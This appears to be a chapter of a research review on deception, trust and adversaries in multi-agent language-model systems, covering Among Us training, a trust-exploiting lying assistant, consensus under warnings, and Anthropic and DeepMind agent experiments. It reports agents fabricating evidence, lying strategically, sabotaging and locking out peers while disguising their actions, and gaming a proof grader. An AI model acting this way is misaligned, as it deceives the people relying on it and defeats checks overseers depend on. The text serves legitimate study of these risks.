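Suppose Green is the impostor and three crewmates are alive. One saw the murder and puts the probability that Green is the impostor at 0.9, while the other two put it at 0.3, so $B$ is 1.5. The witness accuses Green, which raises the other two to 0.7 and 0.6 and $B$ to 2.2, so the witness earns 0.7. Green then accuses the witness, which lowers the other two to 0.5 and 0.4 and $B$ to 1.8. During its own training the impostor receives the same reward with the sign reversed, so Green earns 0.4.

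This reward for speaking doesn't depend on whether the message is true. The witness would have earned the same 0.7 if it had seen nothing and invented its evidence. Training with this reward made the crewmates persuasive, but they sometimes made up evidence to get the right player ejected.

### What each signal added

Sarkar and colleagues first tested the crewmates against a fixed impostor, with one crewmate also fixed, in games with four rooms and four tasks per crewmate. The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Without training on the game, that model and a 7-billion-parameter version each won less than 20% of the time.

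Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards, for winning and completing tasks, produced a much better team. Adding the listening signal raised the win rate by another large amount, and then adding the speaking signal made a relatively small difference. The team trained with both signals won about twice as often as the one trained on the game's rewards alone, and more than three times as often as the untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

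Training on the listening signal alone raised the small model's accuracy at identifying the impostor from 20% to 62%. The larger model reached 65% with the same training and 22% without it, so training mattered far more than size. The game's rewards could not replace the listening signal. When Sarkar and colleagues continued training a model that could already identify impostors, using only the game's rewards, it soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability.

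The speaking signal added little, partly because the models already shared their suspicions in discussion without being rewarded for it. Those messages became useful once teammates had learned to listen.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from messages. The listening signal also teaches a crewmate to identify the impostor from what it saw before the discussion, such as a player committing a murder. Sarkar and colleagues did not compare their crewmates with a team that had the same training but no discussion, which would separate the effect of better listening from that of better reasoning about observations.

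### When the impostor learns as well

A team that beats a fixed impostor may only have learned that impostor's habits. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained new impostors against the crewmates, then new crewmates against those impostors, and repeated this several times. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% across three training runs. Even crewmates from the first round of training did fairly well against an impostor trained specifically to beat them.

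The impostors learned to copy the way crewmates talked and to accuse someone else when they came under suspicion. This sometimes worked, because crewmates who had not seen the murder had little other evidence and tended to support whatever another player claimed. Simply naming a player also made others more likely to vote against that player.

This is some of the best evidence in the field that learned communication can survive an adversary that also learns to use the channel. However, the agents began with a shared language, so they didn't have to invent one while an adversary interfered. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so a win rate above one half does not mean that they usually identified the impostor.

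The training also produced a strategy that resembles the secret password in hidden-role games. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on staying silent during the discussion, so that only the impostor spoke and everyone voted it out. The team won almost every game in the first round of training, but the strategy would fail as soon as an impostor learned to keep quiet too, or if a crewmate came from another team. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this convention from forming by always including one crewmate with a fixed policy, who could not adopt it.

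The training also penalised the models for moving too far from the original language model, so that they would keep using ordinary language. When the penalty was too small, the agents began to send random text and stopped improving.

### Vague answers from untrained impostors

Impostors with no special training lied much less effectively in another version of Among Us. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games between agents that all used the language model Llama 3.2. No agent was trained on the game, but the prompts told each one its role, its objective and the rules, so the crewmates knew that impostors existed.

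Milkowski and Weninger sorted deceptive statements into three kinds. Falsification is stating something false, concealment is leaving out a relevant fact, and equivocation is being vague enough to mislead without saying anything false. A typical equivocation would be "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest could not be classified.

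None of the three predicted who won. Equivocation accounted for 93.4% of deceptive statements in games the crewmates won and 90.5% in games they lost, and the overall mix did not differ significantly. The outcome depended a good deal on the number of impostors and on whether the crewmates ejected anyone, but hardly at all on how much the agents talked.

These percentages depend on a difficult judgement, because a crewmate who really saw nothing might say the same sentence that an impostor uses to mislead. Another language model, Gemini, labelled the statements. On a sample of 50, it agreed with human coders 86% of the time, but the two humans agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If both humans had labelled 91% of the sample as equivocation, they would have agreed at least 82% of the time, so at least one of them must have labelled less than 91% that way.

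Equivocation was also more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But a game with more ejections has more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. The result would be more convincing if they had compared the share of evasive statements before and after someone accused the speaker.

The finding that deception rarely helped may not apply to other models or games. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) reports that language-model players in Mafia were consistently harder to detect than human ones. Mafia players have less evidence to check claims against, so a plausible story may be more useful there. We can infer little from either result about what an impostor would learn from reinforcement learning. An untrained impostor has had no chance to learn which lies work, while Sarkar and colleagues rewarded their impostors for every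 lie that shifted suspicion away from them.

### An assistant that plans around trust

An adversary can also learn when to lie by predicting how a lie will affect its teammates' trust. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues built such an adversary and tested it on people in *Learning to Lie* (2026). In the experiment, first described in a 2025 version of the paper, 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. The students knew they had to judge the assistant for themselves, but not that it would turn against them, so they were in the unsuspected condition.

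In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each then divided a fixed number of points among the three students and the assistant. The team scored the points given to members who had answered correctly, and everyone then learned the right answer. The points therefore measure trust directly, and most of the trained teams in this field do not provide such a measure.

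For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time and did not attack. In each of the other 15, it decided whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student with the best record so far, if that student was wrong in that round. The lie looked credible because a trusted person had reached the same answer independently.

To choose its moments, the assistant used a model of trust and planned ahead. One version, based on psychological research, represents trust as

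$$t \sim \text{Beta}(1 + w_s n_s,\ 1 + w_f n_f),$$

where $n_s$ and $n_f$ count the assistant's right and wrong answers, and $w_s$ and $w_f$ measure how strongly people react to each. With both weights at 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75. One more wrong answer lowers it to 0.69, while a right one raises it to 0.77. A lie gains something now and reduces the influence of later lies, so the assistant should save its lies for rounds where they cost the team most. The other version replaced this formula with a neural network trained on data from human teams.

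Both versions lowered the team's average score compared with the first ten rounds. The drop was statistically significant for the neural network ($p < 0.01$) but not for the psychological model ($p = 0.12$). The students learned to give the assistant fewer points, but only after it had done much of the harm. They did not learn to rely more on their best teammate.

No team played the last 15 rounds with an assistant that stayed honest, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the drop. An assistant that lied at random would have been another useful comparison. The neural-network attacker did more damage than the other version ($p < 0.05$), which suggests that a better model of trust helps the attacker, but the two versions also differed in their rewards and in how far ahead they planned.

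Musaffar and colleagues also tested four language models on the games. Each model received the record of right and wrong answers, the students' conversation and the current answers, then divided the points itself. All four scored worse in the rounds with attacks. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams, and the other three did slightly worse. For GPT-4o-mini, reading the conversation helped more than a longer record of past answers. The conversation may have shown how sure each student was, which the record did not include.

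The attacker had planned its lies for the students and did not adapt to the models, so an attack designed for a particular model might do more harm. Only the attacker used reinforcement learning. The students learned from the revealed answers, while the language models adjusted their trust based on the text in their context.

### Warning the agents in words

Telling a team that it may contain adversaries can make it less effective even when it contains none. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to agree on a number. Each agent started with its own number and had no stake in which one the group chose. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop.

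Groups made up only of honest Qwen3-14B agents reached a valid agreement 75.4% of the time when the prompt contained no warning, and 59.1% of the time when it warned that malicious agents might be present. The warned groups also took about twice as long. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt alone. However, some of the gap may come from reassurance in the prompt without a warning, which is described in the paper's main text as not mentioning adversaries but, in its published wording, assures the agents that there are none.

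Berdoz and colleagues measured the warning's effect only in honest groups, where it lowered the success rate by 16.3 percentage points. A warning might still be worth giving if it helped enough when an adversary was present. With a hypothetical gain of 30 points in those groups, it would raise the average success rate only if more than 35% of groups contained an adversary.

Groups of eight honest agents succeeded less often when between one and four malicious agents were added, mainly because the groups ran out of time rather than because they settled on a bad number. The instructions may have contributed. The warned agents were told in one line that everyone had to propose the same number to win, but in another that only the honest agents had to agree. An honest agent that followed the first line would keep waiting for an adversary that did not intend to agree.

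Agents can sometimes learn to distrust a source without being warned about it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which a language model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the model could catch the liar by comparing them, but its instructions never mentioned that a source might be unreliable. In tests with higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

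The scout lied at a steady rate, so the test doesn't cover an adversary that earns trust before lying. Overlapping reports also made the task easier, as they did for the message filter of Mitchell and colleagues. Anthropic tested groups of four honest agents that each held partly different information. The facts they all shared instead favored the wrong choice, and the facts favoring the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

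Telling agents to be more sceptical might help against the lying scout but make these groups perform worse, because an agent with unique information looks much like a liar. AME had the same difficulty when it outvoted the only robot that had seen the beacon. Language models have an advantage in principle, because an agent can explain why its information matters and the others can ask questions, but Anthropic's results suggest that many current models use this ability poorly.

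### Sabotage that nobody assigned

Another of Anthropic's experiments had no designated adversary. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They began to undo one another's work, lock one another out and disguise what they were doing.

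The agents' aims conflicted, but none of them had a reason to harm the others beyond finishing its own task. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent also became harmful because of competition, without being rewarded for harm. Unlike that agent, the language-model agents acted on a false belief about their peers' motives, which communication could correct. In many runs, they explained their instructions to each other, apologised and agreed to stop. A truce ended 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours.

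More capable agents were not always gentler. The Mythos models often locked the others out before they made peace. Anthropic did not train any of the agents for this situation, so the experiment shows their default behavior, not what they could learn if rewarded for cooperation.

Agents can also act against a dishonest peer without being told to. The Indian Express describes a Google DeepMind paper from September 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers asked 100 agents to prove mathematical conjectures and gave them a message board, a shared library and private messages. The article mentions a restriction on deceiving the program that graded the proofs, but no warning about dishonest peers.

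Within an hour, some agents had found a way to get credit for conjectures without really proving them, and the method spread through the shared channels. A few other agents then used the same channels to oppose it. They checked suspicious proofs, alerted their peers, made formal complaints and proposed ways to fix the grading. No human started either the cheating or the opposition.

A proof is unusually well suited to argument because any agent can examine it without trusting the sender. When a robot falsely reports a beacon in an empty room, the other robots have nothing comparable to inspect. The cheating agents also differ from a saboteur that wants the team to fail, because they pursued the team's measured goal by illegitimate means. Such opposition might be rarer where the evidence is harder to check or where agents gain more by staying silent.

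The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents had improvised their own channels, while DeepMind's agents used channels that the researchers had provided and could monitor. The DeepMind paper recommends open, monitored channels partly for this reason, but the two swarms also had different tasks. To test whether the channel made the difference, researchers would have to give the same agents the same task and change only who could read their messages.
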